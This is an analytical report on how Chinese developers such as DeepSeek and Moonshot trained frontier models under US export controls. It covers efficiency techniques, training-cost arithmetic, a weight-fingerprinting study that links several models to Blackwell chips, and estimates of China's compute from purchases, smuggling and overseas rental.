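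All these comparisons depend on what developers release and when. CAISI's charts of overall capability compare publicly released models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. In July, scaling01 argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were probably holding back their strongest models because the legal position was unclear, though this was an inference from outside the companies. scaling01 also argued that American developers' longer safety testing might add another month to the true lead. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too. If they release models sooner after training than American companies do, the time between release dates will understate how far behind they are.

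## How did Chinese developers build strong models with fewer and weaker chips?

Chinese developers built strong models partly by getting more out of each chip. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a Hopper chip that Nvidia made for sale to China. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the design and the training costs.

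### What the H800 lacked

The H800's links to other chips in the same server carry 400 gigabytes a second, against 900 for the H100, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers. The 400 gigabytes include traffic in both directions, so the limit is 200 each way, and DeepSeek got about 160 in practice. Data travel between servers over a separate network at about 50 gigabytes a second per chip. The H800 is also slower than the H100 at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but hardly for AI.

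DeepSeek also had few chips. Its network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000.

### A mixture of experts

In a conventional, or dense, model, every token passes through all the parameters. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, about 5.5%, for each token. In 58 of its 61 layers, much of the calculation is done by small networks called experts, of which each layer has 257. One expert processes every token. A router scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token, picks the eight with the highest scores and combines their outputs in proportion to those scores. The extra parameters let the model store more of what it learns, while the arithmetic per token grows only with the number of experts used.

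Zhao and colleagues report that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that the American company Meta released in July 2024, takes 2,448 billion, nearly ten times as many. A dense Qwen model from Alibaba takes 394 billion, although it has about a ninth of V3's parameters.

Much of this saving disappears if the router sends most tokens to a few experts, because the chips that hold the others then sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small positive or negative number to each expert's score, which affected only the router's choice of experts. After every training step, the software lowered this number for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

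### Hiding the traffic between chips

A mixture of experts needs less arithmetic but more communication between chips, which is the H800's weak point. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so in each of these layers tokens have to travel to their experts and the results back. DeepSeek estimated that the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating.

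DeepSeek first reduced the traffic by restricting each token to experts on at most four of the eight servers. The system sends the token over the slower network once to each server with a chosen expert, and the chips inside that server pass it on over their faster links. Each token therefore needs at most four slow transfers instead of up to eight. The drawback is that the router sometimes has to skip an expert that suits the token better.

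DeepSeek then scheduled the remaining data transfers to run while the chips were calculating. Its method, DualPipe, feeds small batches of training text through the layers from both ends at once, so that while a chip calculates for one batch, the data for another are in transit. The engineers reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processor cores (about 15%) for moving data, and wrote parts of the software for this in a language close to the chip's own instructions. They also avoided splitting a single multiplication across several chips, a common practice that would have required constant exchanges over the links Nvidia had slowed. DeepSeek reports that nearly all communication then overlapped with calculation.

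### Shorter numbers and a smaller memory

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers. V3 did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory and can in theory be multiplied twice as fast. But eight bits can represent at most 256 values, so a single very large number can make all the others that share its scale round to nearly zero. DeepSeek therefore gave each small block of numbers its own scale. A block was 128 values for intermediate results and a 128-by-128 square for parameters.

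A second problem was that Hopper chips keep only about 14 bits of the running total when they add up 8-bit products. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 terms, the error reached nearly 2%. The engineers had the chip move its partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 terms, and they kept sensitive parts of the model, including attention (the part that relates each token to earlier ones), at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

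DeepSeek also reduced the memory V3 needs to run. While a model writes, it keeps a cache of numbers, known as keys and values, for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. With long texts, reading this cache can limit the model's speed. V3 stores a compressed version with 576 numbers per token in each layer, instead of the 32,768 that its 128 attention heads would otherwise need. At two bytes per number and 61 layers, this is 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest V3 can handle, the cache takes up 9 gigabytes, while Llama's would take up 66. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

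Both techniques could also help developers who were free to buy any chip, because the H100 has the same flaw in 8-bit addition and the same amount of memory as the H800. Neither technique is related to the H800's slow links.

### Checking the training figures

V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, its training compute was

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

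DeepSeek reports that pre-training took 2.664 million H800-hours, or 54 days on 2,048 chips. That works out to about 343 trillion useful operations per second per chip, some 35% of the chip's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. A more exact count of 250 billion operations per token, which includes attention, gives 386 trillion per second. Zhao and colleagues separately measured 385 trillion on the cluster.

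All these figures come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows only that its account is consistent. But anyone can count the parameters in the published model, and the speed is unremarkable. Meta reported that its H100s ran at 38% to 43% of their peak when it trained Llama 3.1 405B. Readers have to trust DeepSeek only for the number of tokens. The declared chips were enough to train the model DeepSeek described, though some people suspected at the time that the company had secretly used many H100s. The comparison with Meta also suggests that the slow links reduced V3's training speed only slightly, although 8-bit arithmetic may have made up for some of the loss.

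Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and reported using 30.8 million H100-hours. Both figures are about eleven times those for V3, yet V3 did better in DeepSeek's tests. Llama was a dense model released five months earlier, however, which makes V3 look better by comparison. The leading closed models would be a better standard, but their developers don't publish such figures. Epoch AI has estimated about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's original GPT-4, from March 2023. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. DeepSeek considered V3 comparable to that model, which was then about six months old. On these figures, V3 was several times cheaper to train than its American equivalents, but not a hundred times cheaper.

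### What the $5.6 million covers

The best-known figure about V3 is its training cost of $5.576 million, which DeepSeek calculated by multiplying the hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
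| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The figure covers the final training run. The report states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, and there is no entry for salaries or data. The figure also cannot include the cost of training the reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's post-training, because 5,000 hours would not have been enough to train one.

Trial runs alone could add up to a large sum. To test 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained a model about the size of V3's predecessor, DeepSeek-V2, on roughly a trillion tokens and compared it with a 16-bit version. At V3's speed, each run would have taken about 110,000 chip-hours. Both runs together would have cost about $450,000, or 8% of the published total, to test one technique at one model size.

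The cost of renting chips for a training run also differs from the cost of buying them. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per H800, the 2,048 chips used for V3's final run would have cost $61 million before DeepSeek paid for networks, buildings or electricity. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis, an outside research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion. The chips included H800s, H100s and H20s, which are far slower at training than the other two. If that estimate is right, V3's final run used about 4% of the company's chips.

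The two sums are compatible because one is the cost of repeating a successful training run and the other is the cost of building and running a company that can produce one. The figure of 50,000 chips is harder to reconcile with the engineers' remark that regulation had limited them to 2,000. Both could be true if the remark was about one cluster and the other chips were elsewhere, arrived later, or were being used for experiments and serving users. For a coalition estimating how many chips an outsider needs, the larger figure is probably the better guide, though it is less certain.

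### R1 and reinforcement learning

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which, like OpenAI's o1, works through a problem at length before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company made R1 from V3's base model using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

The training software gives the model a question with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem, and has it make 16 attempts. A program then gives each attempt a reward r for a correct result in the right format. The software compares every attempt with the rest of its group:

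A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If four of the 16 attempts are right and get 1 while the others get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The older standard method trains a second model to predict how well each attempt will do. Using the group's average instead saves the memory and compute that model would need.

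DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, using only this method. Its score on a school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added worked examples and further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on the competition, compared with 79.2% for o1, but o1 scored higher on graduate-level science, 75.7% to 71.5%.

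This stage took 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rent: 101,000 hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for preparing data and 41,000 for R1. It would have taken three days on V3's whole cluster. The figure leaves out the cost of training the base model and of preliminary experiments with a smaller model on older A100 chips. At that rent, training V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million.

R1 was cheap to train partly because its method was new and nobody had yet spent much on it. At that stage, a company with few chips can use a technique at about the same scale as a company with many. It no longer can once the leaders scale the technique up, so one quick catch-up is poor evidence about how quick the next will be.

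### DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek's next generation came out in April 2026 in two sizes, Pro and Flash. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the number of active parameters and training tokens for both, so the same formula yields their approximate training compute. (It leaves out attention and post-training, so the true totals are higher.)

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Training compute |
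|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

Flash is the best measure of progress in efficiency. It took about a quarter less compute to train than V3, yet its base model beat that of V3.2, an improved version of V3, on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's internal tests. Pro used about three times as much compute as V3 and would have taken more than five months to train on V3's cluster.

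The largest change concerns long texts. In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. V4 alternates between two methods that reduce this work. In some layers, it merges the cached numbers of several neighbouring tokens into one entry, and a quick search selects the few entries to compare with the new token. In other layers, it merges far more tokens into each entry and compares the new token with all the entries. If it merged a hundred at a time, a million tokens would become 10,000 entries. Both methods leave the most recent tokens uncompressed. For a text of a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% as many operations per new token as V3.2 and a cache 10% the size.

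DeepSeek also stores the experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers. This saves memory, but on existing chips it doesn't speed up the arithmetic. To train most of the model, DeepSeek used Muon, a newer rule for adjusting parameters, instead of the standard one, and found that training was faster and more stable. Keller Jordan and colleagues published Muon in 2024. Moonshot adapted it for large models in 2025, reported that it roughly halved the compute needed for training, and used a version of it for Kimi K2.

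V4 hides communication even better than V3. Its software divides the experts into small groups, so that while the chips calculate for one group, they receive tokens for the next and send out the results of the previous one. DeepSeek tested this on Nvidia's and Huawei's chips and found that it ran the model 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as software without the overlap. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, each gigabyte a second of link speed is enough to hide the communication for 6.1 trillion operations a second, and faster links add little beyond that. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second, about the H800's peak in 16-bit arithmetic, would therefore need about 163 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek got almost exactly that speed from the H800's slowed links inside a server, though the network between servers is slower.

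Even so, DeepSeek itself put V4 Pro about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning, a shorter lag than CAISI's estimate of eight months.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and also handles texts of a million tokens. Its training compute depends on how many of those parameters are active for each token. If K3 matched V4 Pro in active share and number of training tokens, its training would have taken about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, five times V3's total and a little under half of Llama's. This figure is only illustrative, but a model this large is hardly frugal. Its price also suggests this. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not price K3 as a cheap substitute. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

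### Does efficiency defeat the restrictions?

Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% on 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had expected. By similar reasoning, if two thousand restricted chips are enough to train a leading model, export controls can't keep China from the frontier by limiting its supply of chips.

V3 is weak evidence that developers can build strong models with weaker chips, because its chips were as good as H100s for training apart from the slower links between them. V3 does show that slowing the links was a poor way to hold back a skilled developer, but the 2023 rule had already abandoned that approach. V3 doesn't show what DeepSeek could have done without any Hopper chips.

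Another problem with the argument is that the leaders can use the same methods. A model's capability depends roughly on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute, and the follower publishes a method that triples what either can get out of a chip. Once the leader adopts it, both have three times as much effective compute as before, and the leader still has ten times as much as the follower. The follower will reach any fixed level of capability sooner, but its lag behind the frontier may not shrink.

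It is unclear how far American developers have adopted DeepSeek's methods. DeepSeek publishes its models, its techniques and much of its software, so nothing prevents them. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their designs secret, and they may already have had equivalents. Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly in line with the normal fall in training costs, though he supports export controls and so had a reason to play the model down. Nvidia had built scaling by small blocks into its Blackwell chips before V3 came out, so developers who can buy Blackwell don't have to program it by hand, as DeepSeek did.

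Chinese developers also use methods from American companies. Mixtures of experts owe much to work at Google from 2017 onwards. DeepSeek trained V3 to predict two tokens at a time, which builds on a paper from Meta and lets the model write up to 1.8 times as fast. *DeepSeek-V4* credits OpenAI with a detail of the model's attention mechanism.

There is better evidence that developers use the compute they save to train larger models. Zhao and colleagues list Google, xAI and Meta among the companies with clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, at a time when DeepSeek was training on two thousand. DeepSeek did the same on a smaller scale when it tripled its training compute for V4 Pro, even though Flash shows that it could have made a better model than V3 with less compute. If efficiency could fully replace chips, DeepSeek would have had little reason to build Pro.

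The controls may have pushed Chinese researchers towards efficiency, which would offset part of the controls' effect. DeepSeek's engineers say the H800's slow links led them to limit each token to four servers and to avoid splitting multiplications across chips. But these measures mostly recovered speed that the restriction had taken away, and they would give a developer with H100s little advantage. DeepSeek dropped the four-server limit in V4.

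The case that export controls led to more efficient methods is weaker for techniques that would help any developer, because every company that pays for chips has a reason to economise. Zhao and colleagues compare DeepSeek with Mistral, a French start-up that was also trying to build leading models on a small budget, although no export control kept it from buying Nvidia's best chips. They also list Alibaba and ByteDance, both Chinese, among the companies with very large clusters. DeepSeek's shortage of chips was therefore partly due to its being a small company. Separating the effect of export controls from that of company size would require comparing how fast Chinese and American methods improved before and after October 2022, but the leading American developers stopped publishing the necessary details at about that time. Even if scarcity did produce better methods, DeepSeek shared most of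 them publicly, so China's gain relative to the frontier would be smaller than its gain in efficiency.

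## Which chips trained the newest Chinese models, and how were they obtained?

Chinese developers probably trained several of their strongest models of 2026 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could not legally buy, but they haven't confirmed it. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) that DeepSeek's report on V4, unlike its report on V3, doesn't name the training chips. This omission is common, and Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of the models it analyzed.

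The best evidence comes from the models' files. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a study of traces that the original hardware left in published models. The table combines his results with the developers' disclosures and American officials' allegations.

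| Developer | Model | Released | Chip | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | December 2024 | H800 | Disclosed; weights match Hopper |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash | April 2026 | B200 or B300 | Alleged by an official; inferred from the weights and reproduced on a real chip |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | Alleged by an official; inferred from the weights |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | By October 2026 | Unknown | No trace found |
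| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | H800 | Disclosed; weights match Hopper |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | H800 | Disclosed; weights match Hopper |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.7-Code | June 2026 | Hopper, with a small part from a B200 or B300 | Inferred from the weights |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | Alleged by an official; inferred from the weights and reproduced on a real chip |
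| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | Inferred from the weights |
| MiniMax | M2.7 | April 2026 | Hopper | Inferred from the weights |
| MiniMax | M3 | June 2026 | B200 or B300 | Inferred from the weights |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash | August 2026 | Hopper | Inferred from the weights |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | Inferred from the weights |
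| Alibaba | Newest Qwen with a readable trace | By November 2026 | Hopper | Inferred from the weights |
| Z.ai | Newest GLM with a readable trace | By November 2026 | Hopper | Inferred from the weights |
| Meituan | LongCat-2.0 | By November 2026 | "AI ASIC superpods" | Developer's statement; no Nvidia trace found |

When a model's weights are the only evidence, "Hopper" could mean the H800, H100 or H200, because all three leave the same trace in them.

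### How a model's files reveal its chips

Before training begins, software fills the model's parameters, or weights, with random-looking numbers, a step called initialisation. A generator calculates these numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. PyTorch, the software most developers use, divides this work among many threads, which run in parallel on the chip. The number of threads depends on how many processor cores the chip has, and it determines where in the model each number ends up.

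Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* repeats DePue's simplified example, in which the first worker's numbers go into positions 1, 49 and 97 if 48 workers share the job, and positions 1, 41 and 81 if 40 do. For real chips, Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* gives core counts of 132 for Hopper, 148 for the B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300, with 2,048 threads per core. One thread's successive numbers are therefore 270,336 places apart on a Hopper chip, 303,104 on a B200 and 311,296 on a GB200.

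Training then changes almost all the weights. But a model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and the rows for tokens that never occur in the training text can keep their original values. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and core count for one that would reproduce these leftover values, and tested the best candidates on weights he had kept out of the search.

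With so many attempts, some combinations will match by chance. Unemployment Labs measures each match in sigma, the distance from ordinary random variation, and expects the best chance match to reach about 8 sigma. For the six models that matched Blackwell, the strongest matches ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma.

DePue also ran PyTorch on real chips. V3 and V4 Flash made a good comparison because he had found the same seed in both. An H100 reproduced all 57,344 of V3's surviving original values and a B300 did not, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). For V4 Flash, the H100 reproduced none of the 469 selected rows, while the B300 reproduced 445 exactly and another 16 closely. Training had partly altered the other eight. Changing the seed by one eliminated the match. For Kimi K3, a rented GB200 reproduced all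 13 surviving rows that DePue tested.

He also checked the method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and the results matched the developers' statements in every case. One was Nvidia's own Nemotron-3 Ultra, whose technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training. The model's weights indicate 152 cores, as Kimi K3's do.

### When the developers changed chips, and how many they needed

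The switch to Blackwell was recent and far from universal. Moonshot's models match Hopper up to January 2026 and Blackwell from July. K2.7-Code, which Moonshot posted six weeks before K3, combines older weights from Hopper chips with a small part that matches the B200 or B300. The newest models that Unemployment Labs could read from Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun match Hopper, like those from Alibaba and Z.ai. If K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, as DePue suspects, the six Blackwell models represent fewer than six full training runs.

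Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on large clusters of purpose-built AI chips. DePue found no Nvidia trace in the model, but this is weak support for Meituan's statement because DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash showed no trace either. A trace can be missing because training erased the original values or because other software arranged them differently.

DePue estimated the size of each cluster by dividing the model's training compute by what one chip could do in two or three months at 35% of its peak speed. Training V4 Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A Blackwell chip performs at most about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so at 35% of that speed it would perform about 5 × 10²¹ in 75 days. At that rate, training V4 Pro would take about 1,900 chips, close to DePue's estimate of 2,000 to 2,500. He puts K3 at 2,000 to 3,000 chips, V4 Flash at 1,000 to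 1,500, Ling-3.1-flash at 1,100 to 1,650 and MiniMax-M3 at 500 to 600. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, and DeepSeek disclosed that it used 2,048.

These estimates are much less certain than the chip matches. The full range for K3 is 1,000 to 8,000 chips, and The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) notes that the researchers lacked confidence in their counts. The published numbers also changed. The day after the study came out, *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* gave 4,500 chips for K3 and about 12,000 for all five runs, whereas the estimates above add up to about 8,000. The figures cover only the final training runs, not experiments or the chips that serve users.

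### How far to trust the study

A specially configured AMD chip could leave the same trace. The MI300X normally has 304 working cores, but DePue showed on a real one that it produces the Blackwell pattern if only 148 or 152 are active. He could rule this out for V4 Flash because Nvidia and AMD chips round some numbers differently. Kasanmascheff reports that of the 377 surviving values on which the two makers' chips disagree, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. DePue couldn't run this test for the other five models. But a developer using AMD chips would have had to disable the same number of cores across its cluster for no obvious reason, and these chips also need an American licence for export to China.

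The larger gap in the evidence is that the traces show only which chip produced the first random numbers, at initialisation. A developer could then have moved the model to other hardware for training. This seems unlikely for a whole group of models, since initialisation is normally the first step of the training program and takes little time. Still, Unemployment Labs says its results support the inference that Blackwell chips did the training but do not prove it.

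DePue published the study himself, without peer review, soon after leaving OpenAI, which competes with the developers he accuses. Unemployment Labs is a consultancy according to Claburn's *Chinese AI labs are training models on Nvidia's Blackwell despite export controls*, but a nonprofit research group according to Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*. According to *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site Soha, DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently checked the results, but he doesn't name them. Soha also reports that in mid-November the public code covered only five sets of weights, with V4 Pro and K3.1 Pro missing, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on real chips.

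His affiliations matter less because others can check the evidence. The weights are public, and anybody who has the recovered seed and rents a B300 can try to reproduce V4 Flash's rows. The developers could easily respond to the study by naming their hardware, but The Vanguard found no comment from any of them.

### The earlier allegations

American officials and journalists had made similar claims before DePue, without publishing technical evidence. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* put the number of Blackwell chips at several thousand. Unnamed sources said that smugglers had brought them into China through countries where their sale was legal, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Nvidia replied that it had seen nothing to substantiate the claim and that such smuggling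 seemed "far-fetched", according to The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia calls report of China's DeepSeek using banned Blackwell chips 'far-fetched'*.

In February 2026, two months before V4 came out, an unnamed senior official in the Trump administration repeated the claim to Reuters (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained them. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment. The Chinese embassy criticised American export controls in general terms.

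The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that might reveal the use of American chips. V4 still contains unused rows, which may be one such sign. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and also used GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models.

The weights match what both officials said about the generation of chip, and for K3 they are consistent with the particular chip that Kratsios named. This makes the allegations more credible than anonymous claims would be on their own. The weights don't confirm the alleged locations, Inner Mongolia and Thailand, because a chip leaves the same trace wherever it is used.

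Press coverage of V4's launch emphasised Huawei, and The Straits Times described the model as tailored for Huawei chips. McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, says more narrowly that DeepSeek optimised V4 for inference on Huawei's Ascend chips. That doesn't establish which chips trained V4, because a developer can train a model on one company's chips and run it on another's. A Blackwell chip reproduces 445 rows of V4 Flash exactly, which is evidence against the claim that DeepSeek trained V4 entirely on Huawei chips.

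Whether anybody broke American law depends on where the chips were and who owned them. Shipping Blackwell chips to China requires a licence, and nobody has reported one. The Commerce Department's guidance of May 2026 confirmed that shipping them to a Chinese company's own data centre abroad requires one too. But according to Tom's Hardware, a Chinese company could apparently still rent the same chips legally from a foreign owner when the study came out, a week before the new rental rule. Kratsios's allegation about Moonshot therefore includes one act that would have needed a licence and another that may not have.

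### Where China's computing power comes from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the fullest public count, estimating the supply from each source in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by an H100's, so an H20 counts as 0.15 and a B200 as about 2.5.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
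| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| – before October 2022 (mostly A100) | 63,000 | | 2% |
| – October 2022 to October 2023 (A800, H800) | 155,000 | | 5% |
| – after October 2023 (H20 and AMD's MI308X) | 245,000 | | 9% |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Overseas rental | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
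| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

A second ChinaTalk analyst, working separately, started from how much compute China's AI industry needs and also arrived at about 2.8 million. He warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Peak speed is also an imperfect measure, because it undervalues the H20 for inference and may overvalue Huawei's chips if they fall short of their specifications.

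The total is about a seventh of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives Chinese companies a share of just over 5% at the end of 2025. Much of the difference arises because Epoch AI counts chips that Chinese companies own and leaves out smuggled ones.

### Legal purchases

The chips that Chinese companies bought before the controls now contribute very little computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that they amount to roughly 198,000 A100s, which are a generation older than the H100 and less than a third as fast.

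The year when the H800 was legal mattered more. Chinese customers bought about 116,000 of them, and V3's training cluster used fewer than 2% of that number. Gregory Allen testified to a congressional committee that former officials had told him the government knew by December 2022 that its thresholds were failing. The government changed them ten months later. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to October 2023.

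Nvidia then sold China about 1.5 million H20s. Chinese companies ordered more than $16 billion worth in early 2025, shortly before Washington required a licence to export them (Shilov, 2025, *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x*). Sales did not recover when Washington reversed that decision in the summer, because China restricted H20 imports.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the January rule could permit exports of up to a million H200 chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could manufacture in 2026 (IFP 2026). But the two governments set incompatible conditions. American regulators required buyers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing told its companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*). In November,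 some 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, according to Fernholz. If they entered the mainland, they would add more computing power than all of China's earlier legal purchases combined.

Chinese companies have turned to graphics cards instead. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported in October that they had bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards within a year (*Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*). Reuters reported orders for over 3 million of a newer card, the RTX PRO 5500, at about $11,400 each (*ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, in The Indian Express). Nvidia told its partners that it might deliver only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for. The buyers want the cards mainly for inference, because Nvidia didn't design them to work together in large numbers.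 Some of these cards also carry the Blackwell name, but the traces in the six models match Nvidia's data-centre chips.

### Smuggling

Court records and journalism establish a minimum for how many chips smugglers have tried to divert. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists twelve cases of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, totaling 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of the cases account for nine-tenths of those chips. In one, American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. The indictment states that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 and suggests that more than half of the $2.5 billion worth did overall.

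The second case relies on Bloomberg's reporting about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had recorded only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia has vouched for the company's data centres, and the missing chips aren't necessarily in China, so the total from the twelve cases could be too high. However, undetected smuggling makes it more likely that the total is too low.

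Epoch AI estimated the undetected part in two ways. The first starts from the alleged cases, assumes that between 10% and 80% of diverted chips are detected, and gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each probably sells, and gives a median of 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

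Epoch AI describes this as roughly a third of China's computing power, twice the share in ChinaTalk's count. The estimates differ less than that suggests, because Epoch AI leaves overseas rental out of the total. Putting its 660,000 into ChinaTalk's table would raise smuggling's share from 16% to 22%. (Fernholz attributes to Epoch AI a much higher figure, about two million chips. The April report puts the number of chips at 466,000.)

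Trade statistics also point to large flows of servers into China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Enforcement can reduce this trade. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia began requiring export permits.

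But training a single model takes few chips compared with the number smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025, or some 140,000, were Blackwells. DePue's five training runs would have needed about 8,000. Even if enforcement had stopped nine-tenths of the smuggled Blackwells, the remaining 14,000 or so would have been enough for those runs. Far fewer would have been left for experiments and for serving customers, so tighter enforcement would probably affect those uses first.

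### Overseas rental

Rental is probably the largest source and certainly the least well measured. ChinaTalk's figure comes from a simulation that adds up known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and allows for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty concerns a cluster that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, uses in Johor, Malaysia. A total of one million H100-equivalents is plausible, since *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the computing power available for rent worldwide at about 9 million.

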